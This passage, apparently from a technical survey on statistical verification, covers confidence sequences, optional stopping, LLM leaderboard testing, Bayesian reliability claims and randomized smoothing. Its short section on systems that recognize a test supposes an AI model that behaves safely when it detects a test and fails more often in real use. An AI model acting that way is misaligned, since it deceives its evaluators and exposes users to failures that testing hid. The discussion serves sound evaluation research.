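δᵢ = δ / (i(i + 1))

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, so the chance of an error at any look is at most δ however many looks there are. Putting each δᵢ into the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound gives these margins for δ = 5%:

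| Runs | Error probability for this look | Margin with the split | Margin if this were the only look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | ±4.7 points | ±4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 0.83% | ±3.7 points | ±3.0 points |
| 4,000 | 0.42% | ±2.8 points | ±2.1 points |
| 8,000 | 0.25% | ±2.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| 16,000 | 0.17% | ±1.5 points | ±1.1 points |

If the engineer stops between two looks, the latest interval is still valid, but it doesn't use the runs since then. Kueffner and colleagues analyze how the schedule of looks and the shares of δ affect the width. Halving the share each time works badly with evenly spaced looks. If the engineer looks after every 1,000 runs, the margin never falls below about 1.9 percentage points, no matter how long the simulation continues, because each smaller share widens the interval almost as much as the extra runs narrow it.

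Splitting δ is also wasteful. The first 4,000 runs include the first 2,000, so an estimate that is badly off at one look is likely to be off at the next, and the engineer allows for much the same error twice. In an example from *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), splitting δ over all sample sizes required 880 samples to show that an average was above zero, while a confidence sequence designed for continuous monitoring required 246.

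### Betting against every possible failure probability

A more efficient method treats the runs as a betting game. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) imagine a gambler for every possible value m of the failure probability p. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that p is not m. If a gambler wins a lot, the engineer can rule out that gambler's m.

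For pass-or-fail runs, the bets can take a simple form. Before each run, the gambler predicts a failure probability q from the earlier results. If the run fails, the gambler's money is multiplied by q/m. If it passes, the multiplier is (1 − q)/(1 − m). When p really is m, the average multiplier is

m × q/m + (1 − m) × (1 − q)/(1 − m) = 1

The game is then fair, and no way of choosing q or deciding when to stop can make money on average.

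Jean Ville proved in 1939 that in such a game the chance of ever reaching 1/δ units is at most δ. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 1/δ units. The average amount of money is still at most one unit, so the chance of reaching 1/δ, multiplied by 1/δ, is at most 1. For δ = 5%, the engineer rules out every m whose gambler has reached 20 units. The gambler who bets against the true p has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so the remaining values form a 95% confidence sequence.

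The gambler's money is a likelihood ratio, as in Wald's sequential test, except that the alternative q changes as the results come in. One of the versions that Kueffner and colleagues test amounts to using q = (failures so far + 1)/(runs so far + 2). Multiplying all the factors together then gives a short formula for the money after n runs with f failures:

money = 1 / ((n + 1) × chance of exactly f failures in n runs if p = m)

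The engineer therefore keeps every m for which that chance is greater than δ/(n + 1). The table compares the resulting intervals with the Clopper–Pearson intervals for a controller that fails in 1.5% of its runs.

| Runs | Failures | Clopper–Pearson, number of runs fixed beforehand | Betting sequence, free stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.84% to 2.46% | 0.45% to 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 75 | 1.18% to 1.88% | 0.90% to 2.32% |
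| 20,000 | 300 | 1.34% to 1.68% | 1.16% to 1.90% |

The betting intervals are about twice as wide, so reaching a given width takes roughly four times as many runs. But after 20,000 runs, the betting interval is less than half as wide as the Okamoto–Hoeffding interval for a fixed number of runs.

Free stopping can also reduce the number of runs needed for a given precision. If about 1.5% of runs fail, the betting interval narrows to a total width of 2 percentage points after about 2,500 runs instead of 9,701, and the engineer can stop there without losing the stated confidence. If half of all runs fail, however, the betting sequence needs about 40,000 runs. An engineer who expects few failures has good reason to prefer the betting sequence, but one who expects about half the runs to fail is better off fixing the number of runs in advance.

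Howard and colleagues found that other confidence sequences can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals over a very wide range of sample sizes. For pass-or-fail scores, one of their formulas gives the margin

0.85 × √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n)

At 95% confidence, this margin is 1.5 percentage points after 20,000 runs, which is 1.56 times the Okamoto–Hoeffding margin for a fixed number of runs. After a thousand times as many runs (20 million), the ratio is only slightly higher, at 1.62.

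The law of the iterated logarithm rules out any confidence sequence that shrinks at a faster rate than this formula. But a slower rate may be better for a simulation of ordinary length. All the intervals in a sequence share one error probability, so narrowing the later ones widens the earlier ones. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that sequences with the fastest rate tend to be wider at practical sample sizes.

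### Unsound defaults in model-checking programs

Many programs for statistical model checking have used unsound methods by default. Budde and colleagues examined the default settings of the programs that they knew of. Ten could estimate a probability to a chosen precision, but only two of them, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a method proved sound, which was the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound. Six of the others kept recalculating an interval until it was narrow enough. The remaining two used a method by Chen that seems sound in practice, although nobody has proved this for all values of p.

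The programs did better when the user fixed the number of runs, with five of the eight using a sound method. Budde and colleagues have since changed their program, modes, so that it calculates the number of runs from the worst case of the Clopper–Pearson interval.

Even with a fixed number of runs, an unsound confidence interval for an average cost or reward can miss the true value most of the time. Budde and colleagues found that a textbook 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time in a model where each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of earning a reward of 1,000 and otherwise earns nothing. The true average reward is 1, but there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 runs earns the reward. All the results are then zero, so the interval contains only zero.

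No statistical method can give a useful upper limit without a known maximum reward. A sound lower limit is still possible if rewards are never negative. Budde and colleagues propose a method that counts the largest results as zero before taking the average. With 500 runs and 95% confidence, the top 6.1% of results count as zero.

### Repeated estimates in Markov decision processes

Optional stopping has also invalidated published proofs. Kueffner and colleagues study Markov decision processes, which are models where each step is a choice of action followed by a random outcome. If the outcome probabilities are unknown, a program can estimate them in rounds. It simulates the system, calculates an interval for each probability, and uses these intervals to bound the highest possible chance of reaching some state, such as a collision. If the bounds are too far apart, the program collects more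 data and tries again.

According to Kueffner and colleagues, six earlier works used the full error probability δ in every round. Their proofs wrongly assumed that if the intervals in each round, taken alone, are right with probability at least 1 − δ, then the final answer is too. This doesn't follow because the program looks at the intervals to decide when to stop.

The flaw may have had little practical effect. The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound is so cautious that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case in which programs based on it failed reliably. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the largest recurring errors eventually outgrow the bound's margin, but at 95% confidence this takes about 2 × 10^17 runs, even if half of all runs fail. Programs that use tighter intervals have less protection against the flaw.

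The new method divides δ only once, among all the actions in all the states, and keeps a confidence sequence for each action. The program can then update its bounds after every sample instead of waiting for the end of a round. The most efficient version directly bounds the weighted average that value iteration needs for each action, instead of estimating each outcome's probability separately.

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models. The previous sound method, from 2019, needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model. The new method's most efficient version needed 1.3 times as many, or about 1/38 of what the 2019 method needed.

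Confidence sequences account for only part of this improvement. Kueffner and colleagues also tested an improved version of the old procedure that still worked in rounds but used Clopper–Pearson intervals and reduced the shares of δ more slowly. These two changes achieved much of the improvement on their own, though this version still needed 5.9 times as many samples as the best method for each model, or about 4.5 times as many as the most efficient new version.

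### Testing language models until the answer is clear

Developers of language models have similar reasons to stop tests early, because every answer takes computing time and sometimes human labor. Public leaderboards rank models by their average scores on a set of questions, and people often look at the rankings during testing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the results 200 times during each simulation. Standard methods with a stated error rate of 5% made at least one false claim about the ranking in 30% to 51% of the simulations. The same methods were wrong less than 4% of the time when the researchers checked only once, at a planned point.

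Khosravi and Huo's own method was wrong in 1.6% of the simulations. For each ordered pair of models, an imaginary gambler bets that the first will score higher than the second. If a given ranking is correct, some of these gamblers should not make money. At an error rate of 5%, the method rules out a ranking once those gamblers have an average of 20 units. A question that is easy for one model is often easy for the others, so the models' scores are related, but the average is still a valid measure of evidence.

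The researchers then applied the method to 395 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They stopped testing each model once it was clear whether it belonged in the top three. This took 6.2% of the computation for a full test, largely because most models scored far below the top. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, it took 31%. For the guarantee to hold, the tester must shuffle the questions beforehand, as with the scenarios for the controller.

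A few planned looks may be enough if nobody needs to check the results continuously. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that Stuart Pocock proposed for clinical trials in 1977. The method uses the same stricter multiplier at every look, which is about 2.41 instead of 1.96 when five looks are planned. Arviv and colleagues tested it on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping once the margin reached 2.5 points reduced the amount of testing by 80% compared with a full test. The method assumes that scores are approximately normally distributed and that the tester chooses the maximum number of looks in advance.

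Testers can try to save more by concentrating on the most informative questions, but to keep the estimate unbiased, they have to give more weight to the questions they rarely select. If a question has a tenth of the usual chance of selection, any error in predicting its answer counts ten times as much. In a betting method, the gambler must never be able to lose more money than they have. Because a heavily weighted answer could come up, they have to keep every bet small, so evidence builds up slowly even if that answer never occurs.

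This helps explain a result in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* by Hsu and Shekhar (2026). They built confidence sequences for a single model's accuracy and tested several rules for choosing questions based on earlier models' answers. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, found a similar problem when testing whether an update had made a model better or worse. In their setting, an AI judge predicts the result for each question and people check some of the predictions. The standard rule for a fixed budget, Neyman allocation, mostly has people check questions the judge is unsure about. In simulations, it needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, because people rarely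 checked confident predictions that could still have been badly wrong. Zhou and colleagues instead make the chance of checking a question at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. This needed fewer labels in total than any other method they tested.

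## What statistical confidence says when it replaces a certificate

If the aircraft controller passes 3,000 random runs without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of cases fail. A certificate would establish that none do. The statistical claim is weaker in two ways. It allows for failures in up to 0.1% of cases, and it could be wrong, because a controller that fails more often than that still has up to a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 runs.

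The 0.1% is a proportion of the scenarios. It serves as the tolerance, ε, because it is how far the failure probability, p, may lie above the estimate of zero. The claim would still be true if as many as 999 of the million scenarios failed.

The 95% refers to the random drawing of scenarios, and corresponds to an error probability, δ, of 5%. Even if 0.1% of scenarios fail, there is about a 5% chance that all 3,000 scenarios drawn will pass. The engineer would then make a false claim without having made a mistake.

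Reducing δ does not reduce the number of failing scenarios that the claim allows. After 13,809 clean runs, the engineer could state the same limit with 99.9999% confidence, but 999 scenarios could still fail.

A proof can also set a limit on p, and such a limit has no δ because it doesn't depend on samples. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) describes barrier certificates, which set such limits for systems that behave partly at random. A barrier certificate is a function that gives every state a number. Suppose the number is never negative, is 0.001 at the starting state, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most 0.1%, by the same argument that limits a gambler's chance of a big win in a fair game.

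### Three thousand clean runs

If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit on p is the value at which this chance has fallen to δ:

(1 − p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For δ = 5%, the natural logarithm of δ is almost exactly −3, so δ^(1/n) is about e^(−3/n), which is close to 1 − 3/n. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean runs, it gives 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

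The rule uses all of δ for the upper limit. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval reserves half of δ for errors in the other direction, so its upper limit is higher, about 3.7/n. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the one-sided limit from 0.1% to 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. The rule also assumes the engineer fixed the number of runs beforehand.

Suppose pilots use the controller in 100 million encounters that follow the same distribution as the test scenarios. If p is just under 0.1%, about 100,000 of them will end in a violation. The clean record is compatible with that many violations and also with none, and it does little to narrow the range between them. A controller with a p of 0.01%, which would fail about 10,000 times, has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 runs. Ruling out a p of 0.01% takes many more runs, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the limit on p.

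### Confidence in a test and belief about a system

The 95% describes the test, not this particular controller. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that classical confidence shows how hard a test is for an unreliable system to pass. If the failure rate were above the limit, the controller would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. As with the factory's controllers tested in shuffled order, the chance that a controller with a clean record is bad also depends on how common bad controllers are.

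A Bayesian calculation takes this into account by starting from a prior, a probability distribution for p that expresses what the engineer believes before the runs. It then multiplies the weight of each possible value of p by the chance of the observed results at that value, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The result, called the posterior, does give a probability that p is below 0.1% for the controller on the bench. But the engineer has to supply the prior, and when no run has failed, the answer depends heavily on it.

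| What the engineer assumes before testing | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that p is below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| Nothing (classical confidence) | 2,995 |
| Every value of p is equally likely | 2,994 |
| Jeffreys prior, which favors values near 0 and 1 | about 1,920 |
| A 90% chance that p is at most 0.001%, otherwise the worst case | 755 |
| A 10% chance that p is at most 0.001%, otherwise the worst case | 5,191 |

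The first two rows nearly agree, but anyone who reads classical confidence as a probability about the system is implicitly assuming the prior in the second row. Under that prior, a controller is as likely to fail in more than half of all scenarios as in fewer than half, and few engineers would believe that of a product ready for testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The last two rows of the table use conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed for safety-critical systems. Engineers rarely have grounds for a complete prior, but they may be able to justify a single statement, such as a 90% chance that p is at most 0.001%, based on how similar products have performed or on proofs about part of the design. Infinitely many priors agree with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

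For a clean record, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 0.001%, where a good controller is least likely to pass every run, and the other 10% just above 0.1%, where a bad controller is most likely to pass every run. The odds that the controller is good therefore start at 9 to 1, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.99999/0.999, or about 1.00099. Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 755 clean runs. An engineer who starts at only 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and needs 5,191.

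Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study used classical statistics to calculate that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate, which is the rule of three again. The conservative method requires 69 million miles given a 90% prior belief that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million given a 10% prior belief.

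A strong prior can also count against the car. Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate 20% lower than human drivers' after 43 fatalities takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method, but 79 billion with the conservative method and the 90% prior. The worst prior is now one in which a good car would be almost perfect. Such a car would hardly ever have 43 fatal accidents, so the accidents are very strong evidence that the car is not good.

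Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a claim. The prior that gives the least confidence in a limit on p may not give the lowest chance of getting through the next thousand uses without a failure, so an engineer who uses it for that second claim may be too optimistic.

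### Opponents and auditors

A certificate covers every case, so it still holds if an opponent chooses the inputs. The statistical limit of 0.1% does not protect against this, because an opponent who knows one of the 999 scenarios that might fail can make the controller fail every time.

A list of 3,000 passes is also harder for outsiders to audit than a certificate, because the list doesn't prove that the tester chose the scenarios at random or reported every batch. Suppose p is 0.1% and a dishonest tester runs 20 batches of 3,000. The chance that at least one batch has no failures is 64%, and the tester can publish only that one. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the developers have finished the controller. Otherwise the auditor has to draw a new sample, which takes as much computing as the original test.

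### Moving to new conditions

A statistical limit may stop holding if some scenarios become more common, whereas a certificate that covers those scenarios remains valid. If no scenario becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test, p can grow at most tenfold, so a limit of 0.1% becomes 1%. If scenarios appear that the test distribution left out, the old runs set no limit on how often the controller fails in them.

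Zhao and colleagues considered a car that moves to a second city after 69 million clean miles in the first. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing to support the same claim there. If the assessor is 99% sure, the car needs another 19 million clean miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The 170 million exceeds what the first city required because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the car's safety in the first city but has only a weaker belief about how the two cities compare.

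More driving in the first city eventually makes matters worse, because an extremely long clean record suggests that the car is nearly perfect there, which leaves more room for it to be worse in the other city. The same calculation applies to a new version of the software. A new version can also invalidate a certificate, but a program can often check quickly whether the old certificate still works.

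### Combining separate results

Certificates combine without loss. Suppose one certificate proves that a sensor never misreports a position by more than 50 feet, and another proves that the controller keeps aircraft apart whenever the sensor is that accurate. Together they prove that the sensor and controller keep aircraft apart.

Statistical claims get weaker when engineers combine them. Suppose a system fails only if at least one of its ten components fails, and each component has passed 3,000 runs under the conditions it will meet in the system. Each component's failure probability is then below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. The ten limits add up to 1%. The 5% error probabilities also add up, because the chance that at least one of the ten claims is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound). Engineers can therefore conclude only that the system's failure probability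 is below 1%, with 50% confidence.

Reaching 0.1% with 95% confidence in this way requires a limit of 0.01% and a δ of 0.5% for each component. That takes 52,981 clean runs per component, or about 530,000 altogether. Most of the increase comes from dividing the limit by ten. Dividing only δ would raise the number of runs per component from 2,995 to 5,296. Testing the assembled system directly takes 2,995 runs, so it is usually the better choice when possible.

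Some questions can be answered only by combining estimates. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) studies specifications that compare several executions of a system. One concerns the probability that an attacker's best possible guess matches a user's password. Computing it requires averaging over users' passwords for each guess, then taking the maximum over all guesses.

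Their method divides ε equally between the two levels, because an error in the averages carries over to the maximum. It uses half of δ for the sampling at the outer level and divides the other half among all the estimates at the level below. Suppose there are 100 guesses, each average has to be within 1 percentage point, and the averages may use a total δ of 2.5%. Each guess then gets 0.025% and needs 44,936 runs, about twice as many as a single guess would need with the whole 2.5%. Together, the guesses need about 4.5 million runs.

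In tests on sets of 10,000 to a trillion possible passwords, Ahmadian and Torfah used 17 to 37 million samples. Their estimates were within 0.003 of the true probability, well inside the tolerance of 0.02. But they estimate the maximum by fitting a curve to the largest values in the sample, and the error margin for this relies on approximations that hold only for large samples. The stated δ is therefore less certain for a maximum than for an average.

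### What each kind of evidence takes on trust

| Assumption | Certificate | Sampled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model matches the real system | Needed | Needed, unless the runs use the real system |
| The specification expresses what users need | Needed | Needed |
| The tools work | The checking program | The simulator, the random generator and the judgment of each run |
| Test cases follow the same distribution as real ones | Not needed | Needed |
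| Runs are independent | Not needed | Needed |
| The system behaves the same in tests and in use | Not needed if the proof covers both | Needed |

The distribution of cases is often the weakest assumption. Developers of self-driving cars prefer to test dangerous scenarios, because waiting for them on the road takes too long. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that the share of such tests a car fails is not its failure probability in use. To estimate that probability, testers have to know how often each kind of scenario occurs and weight the results accordingly.

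The same applies to the number of faults that testers fix. A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many of these faults may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

Independence is easy to arrange in a simulator that resets after every run. It is harder in operation, where failures tend to cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model in which a failure is followed by another failure with probability λ. If the overall failure probability is p, the chance of n clean runs is

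(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n − 1)

With independent runs, λ equals p and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. But suppose p is 0.1% and λ is 90%, so failures come in clusters of ten on average. The chance of 3,000 clean runs is then 74% instead of 5%. The engineer would need about 30,000 clean runs to support the same claim that 3,000 would support if the runs were independent.

Doubts about independence can even make a long clean record count against a system. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the earlier evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence must eventually decrease as clean runs accumulate. A good system with a small p and independent runs will eventually fail, but a bad system whose runs are perfectly correlated might never fail during the test, so an extremely long clean record fits the bad system better.

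Even deciding whether a run passed can require assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that repeatedly decides during a drive whether to override the car's planned action. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, an assessor has to simulate what would have happened if it had not braked. Consecutive decisions also concern almost the same traffic, so they are at best approximately independent. If the records show only that the monitor failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, claims based on them can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to be cautious.

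### Systems that can recognize a test

Sampling also fails if the system behaves differently during tests than afterwards. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives the example of a program that outputs 0 for its first million calls and 1 from then on. Any shorter test would give high confidence that the program always outputs 0.

An AI model might do something similar by detecting that a question looks artificial. Suppose a model recognizes 99% of test cases as tests and behaves safely in all of them. In the remaining 1%, and in real use, it fails 10% of the time. Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.1%, while users would experience 10%. Over 100 million uses, the model would fail 10 million times instead of the 100,000 that the tests predicted. More test runs would only make the 0.1% estimate more precise.

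Testers can reduce the problem by drawing cases from records of real use, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. A proof covering all inputs would avoid the problem, because it would apply whether or not an input looked like a test. But such proof methods have not yet scaled to language models.

### Randomized smoothing: a theorem with a sampled input

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to support a claim about worst-case inputs. It addresses a weakness of image classifiers, which may change an image's label when an attacker alters the image too slightly for a person to notice. The specification is that no change smaller than a certain radius alters the label.

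*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from an existing network. The method adds random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in an image. The smoothed classifier gives the image the label that the network is most likely to give a noisy copy of it.

Count a noisy copy as a failure if the network gives it any other label, and let p be the probability of a failure. Cohen and colleagues proved that if p is less than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

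R = σ × z(1 − p)

Here z(1 − p) is defined so that a normally distributed quantity has probability 1 − p of being below its average plus z(1 − p) standard deviations. If p is 1%, z(1 − p) is 2.33, so the radius is 2.33 when σ = 1. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. Changing one pixel value from black to white moves an image a distance of 1, and so does changing 1,000 pixel values by about 0.03 each.

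The proof is based on the worst possible network. An attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, which does the most damage if all the failures lie on that side, beyond a flat boundary. If a fraction p of the cloud lies beyond the boundary, the boundary is σ × z(1 − p) away from the original image. Failures become a majority only once the center of the cloud has crossed the boundary, so no smaller change can alter the label, whatever the network's structure.

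The theorem requires p, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to find the most likely label, then 100,000 new ones to calculate an upper limit on p, with a δ of 0.1%. They need new copies because testing a label on the same sample used to choose it would favor labels that did well by chance. If the upper limit is below one half, they put it into the formula; otherwise, the method abstains.

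With too few samples, the method has to abstain even if every noisy copy gets the same label. At a δ of 0.1%, the upper limit on the failure probability after n copies without a failure is 1 − 0.001^(1/n), or about 6.9/n for large n. The table shows the largest radius the method can certify with σ = 1.

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Upper limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53.6% | none |
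| 10 | 49.9% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.69% | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.069% | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.0069% | 3.81 |

These upper limits apply to any network, even one that gives every image the same label and so has an infinite true radius. The method gives a usable answer on almost any budget, but eventually even ten times as many samples add little to the radius.

If an unlucky sample makes the limit on p too low, the theorem may give too large a radius, and an attacker may be able to change the label within it. The chance of such a sample is at most 0.1% for each image, so over the 50,000 images of a standard test set, up to 50 radii could be wrong on average. An engineer who wants 95% confidence in all of them together can reduce δ to one in a million per image. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.81 to 3.64.

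In 2019 this was the only method that could certify large classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for a radius of 0.5 was correct and certified at that radius on 49% of the images they tested. For a radius of 3, the figure was 12%. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

### Randomized smoothing since 2019

The basic method has changed little. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes typical implementations as using a small sample to choose the label and a much larger one to compute a Clopper–Pearson limit. It also notes that certified accuracy drops sharply if the network was not trained on noisy images.

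*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to another kind of system, a language model that looks for attacks in network traffic. Each certificate uses 20 samples to choose the label and 200 to estimate its probability, with a δ of 0.1%. With so few samples, the radius cannot exceed 1.83σ. The paper also reports how often the method abstains. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains that leaving out abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

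*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) extends the idea to controllers that act step by step. It gives a minimum probability for an event, such as a safe flight, when an opponent disturbs the controller at every step within a total budget. If the sampled lower limit on the event's probability is 99.9% and the target is 99%, the simplest version of the formula allows a total disturbance of 0.76σ. If the limit is below the target, the method certifies nothing, even without a disturbance.

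A larger certified radius may reflect a weaker specification. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies that a safety filter will keep treating an input as unsafe. The filter requires only 0.0046% of noisy copies to be labeled unsafe, instead of half, which adds about 3.9σ to the radius when the noise is normally distributed. But with such a low threshold, the filter will also block harmless inputs if the network occasionally mislabels their noisy copies as unsafe.

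A certified label can also be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show that the label is correct. An image that an attacker has already altered can have a certificate for its false label. They argue that users may mistake the word "certified" for a guarantee of security. Certificates can also be false because computers round numbers. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* constructs a simple classifier for which this happens, and proposes a version of randomized smoothing that avoids it.

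The main practical obstacle is still the amount of computation that sampling requires. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, estimate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images by the original method takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. They train a second network to predict how often noisy copies get the most likely label, so certifying a new image takes one evaluation instead of up to 10,000. On their benchmarks, the share of images correctly classified and certified stays within 0.84 percentage points of the usual method's. After about 100,000 images, the method has saved more computation than the training used.

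Because the second network can be overconfident, Park and colleagues subtract a safety margin from its predictions. They choose the margin using a separate set of images whose noisy copies they have sampled. The sampled limits on those images may be wrong with probability β, and the margin may be too small for a new image with probability γ. By the union bound, the total probability of error, δ, is at most β + γ.

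This δ means something different from the original. Cohen and colleagues' 0.1% applies to any single image, including one that an attacker has chosen, because the only randomness is in the noise. Park and colleagues' guarantee is an average over images from the same distribution as those they used to set the margin, so it does not cover an image that an attacker has picked or altered to make the second network overconfident.

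## Rare failures and the cost of sampling

With 20,000 runs, an engineer can estimate the aircraft controller's failure probability, p, to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever p is. That margin is of little use if p is around one in a million, because it is about 10,000 times as large as p. A controller that fails once in a million scenarios would most likely pass all 20,000 runs, and so would one that fails ten times as often.

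### Measuring the error as a share of p

For rare failures, engineers usually want to limit the relative error, r, which is the size of the error divided by p. The score of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p), so the average of n independent runs typically misses p by √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

r = √((1 − p)/(p × n))

Solving for n gives the number of runs:

n = (1 − p)/(p × r²), or about 1/(p × r²) when p is small

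For p = 10⁻⁶ and r = 0.1, n is 100 million. Those runs would include about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about √100 = 10, or 10%. The precision depends on the number of failures, and rarer failures take more runs to collect. Keeping the error within 10% at 95% confidence takes 3.84 times as many runs, or about 384 million.

| Failure probability | Runs for a typical error of 10% | Time at one second per run |
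|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 million | 11.6 days |
| 1 in a million | about 100 million | 3.2 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 100 billion | about 3,200 years |

With 10,000 processors working in parallel, 100 million runs would take less than three hours.

But the engineer can no longer work out the budget beforehand, because the number of runs needed depends on p, which is unknown. Continuing until 100 runs have failed gives roughly the right precision, but nobody can say how long that will take, just as nobody can say how long a proof search will take. If the budget runs out before any run has failed, the engineer has only an upper limit on p of about three divided by the number of runs.

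For the controller with exactly a million equally likely scenarios, a p of one in a million means that exactly one scenario fails. Estimating p to within 10% would take 100 million random runs, while running every scenario once takes a million and gives p exactly.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's critical systems to be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Two papers from 1993 argued that testing cannot establish that software fails this rarely.

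Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system whose probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. That allows an average of one failure per 10 billion hours. At that rate, testing a single copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce one failure, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take about 114 years.

Butler and Finelli also examined the possible shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions failed independently, each on one flight in 100,000, both would fail on only one flight in 10 billion. But teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A shared fault that appeared on one flight in 100 million would make a joint failure about 100 times more likely. Finding out whether the versions share such a fault takes as much testing as the original problem.

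Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian calculation. Suppose an engineer begins with no preference among possible failure rates and then sees t hours of operation without a failure. The probability of surviving another s hours is

t/(t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. An even chance of lasting a million hours would require a million hours of testing without a failure, or 114 years. An engineer who claims that level of reliability after 1,000 hours of testing must be relying mostly on prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether experience with similar products, fault-tolerant design or formal proof could supply the missing evidence, and concluded that what was available at the time fell far short.

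In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby found a way around part of the problem for systems with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Engineers test one channel, which is complex, and may be able to prove the other perfect because it is simple. The system can fail on a given use only if the complex channel fails on that use and the simple one contains a fault. Whether the simple channel contains a fault is settled before the system is used, so engineers can multiply the two probabilities. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails at most once in a million uses. The 1% is a judgment about how far to trust the proof and its specification, and engineers cannot measure it by running the system, however many times they do so.

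Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Strigini suggested requiring less evidence at the start, because a new system used on only a few journeys doesn't need evidence that would cover a whole fleet's lifetime. Each period of safe operation can then justify a somewhat longer one. This matches how companies often introduce new vehicles, but the evidence for the later periods comes from exposing the public to the risk.

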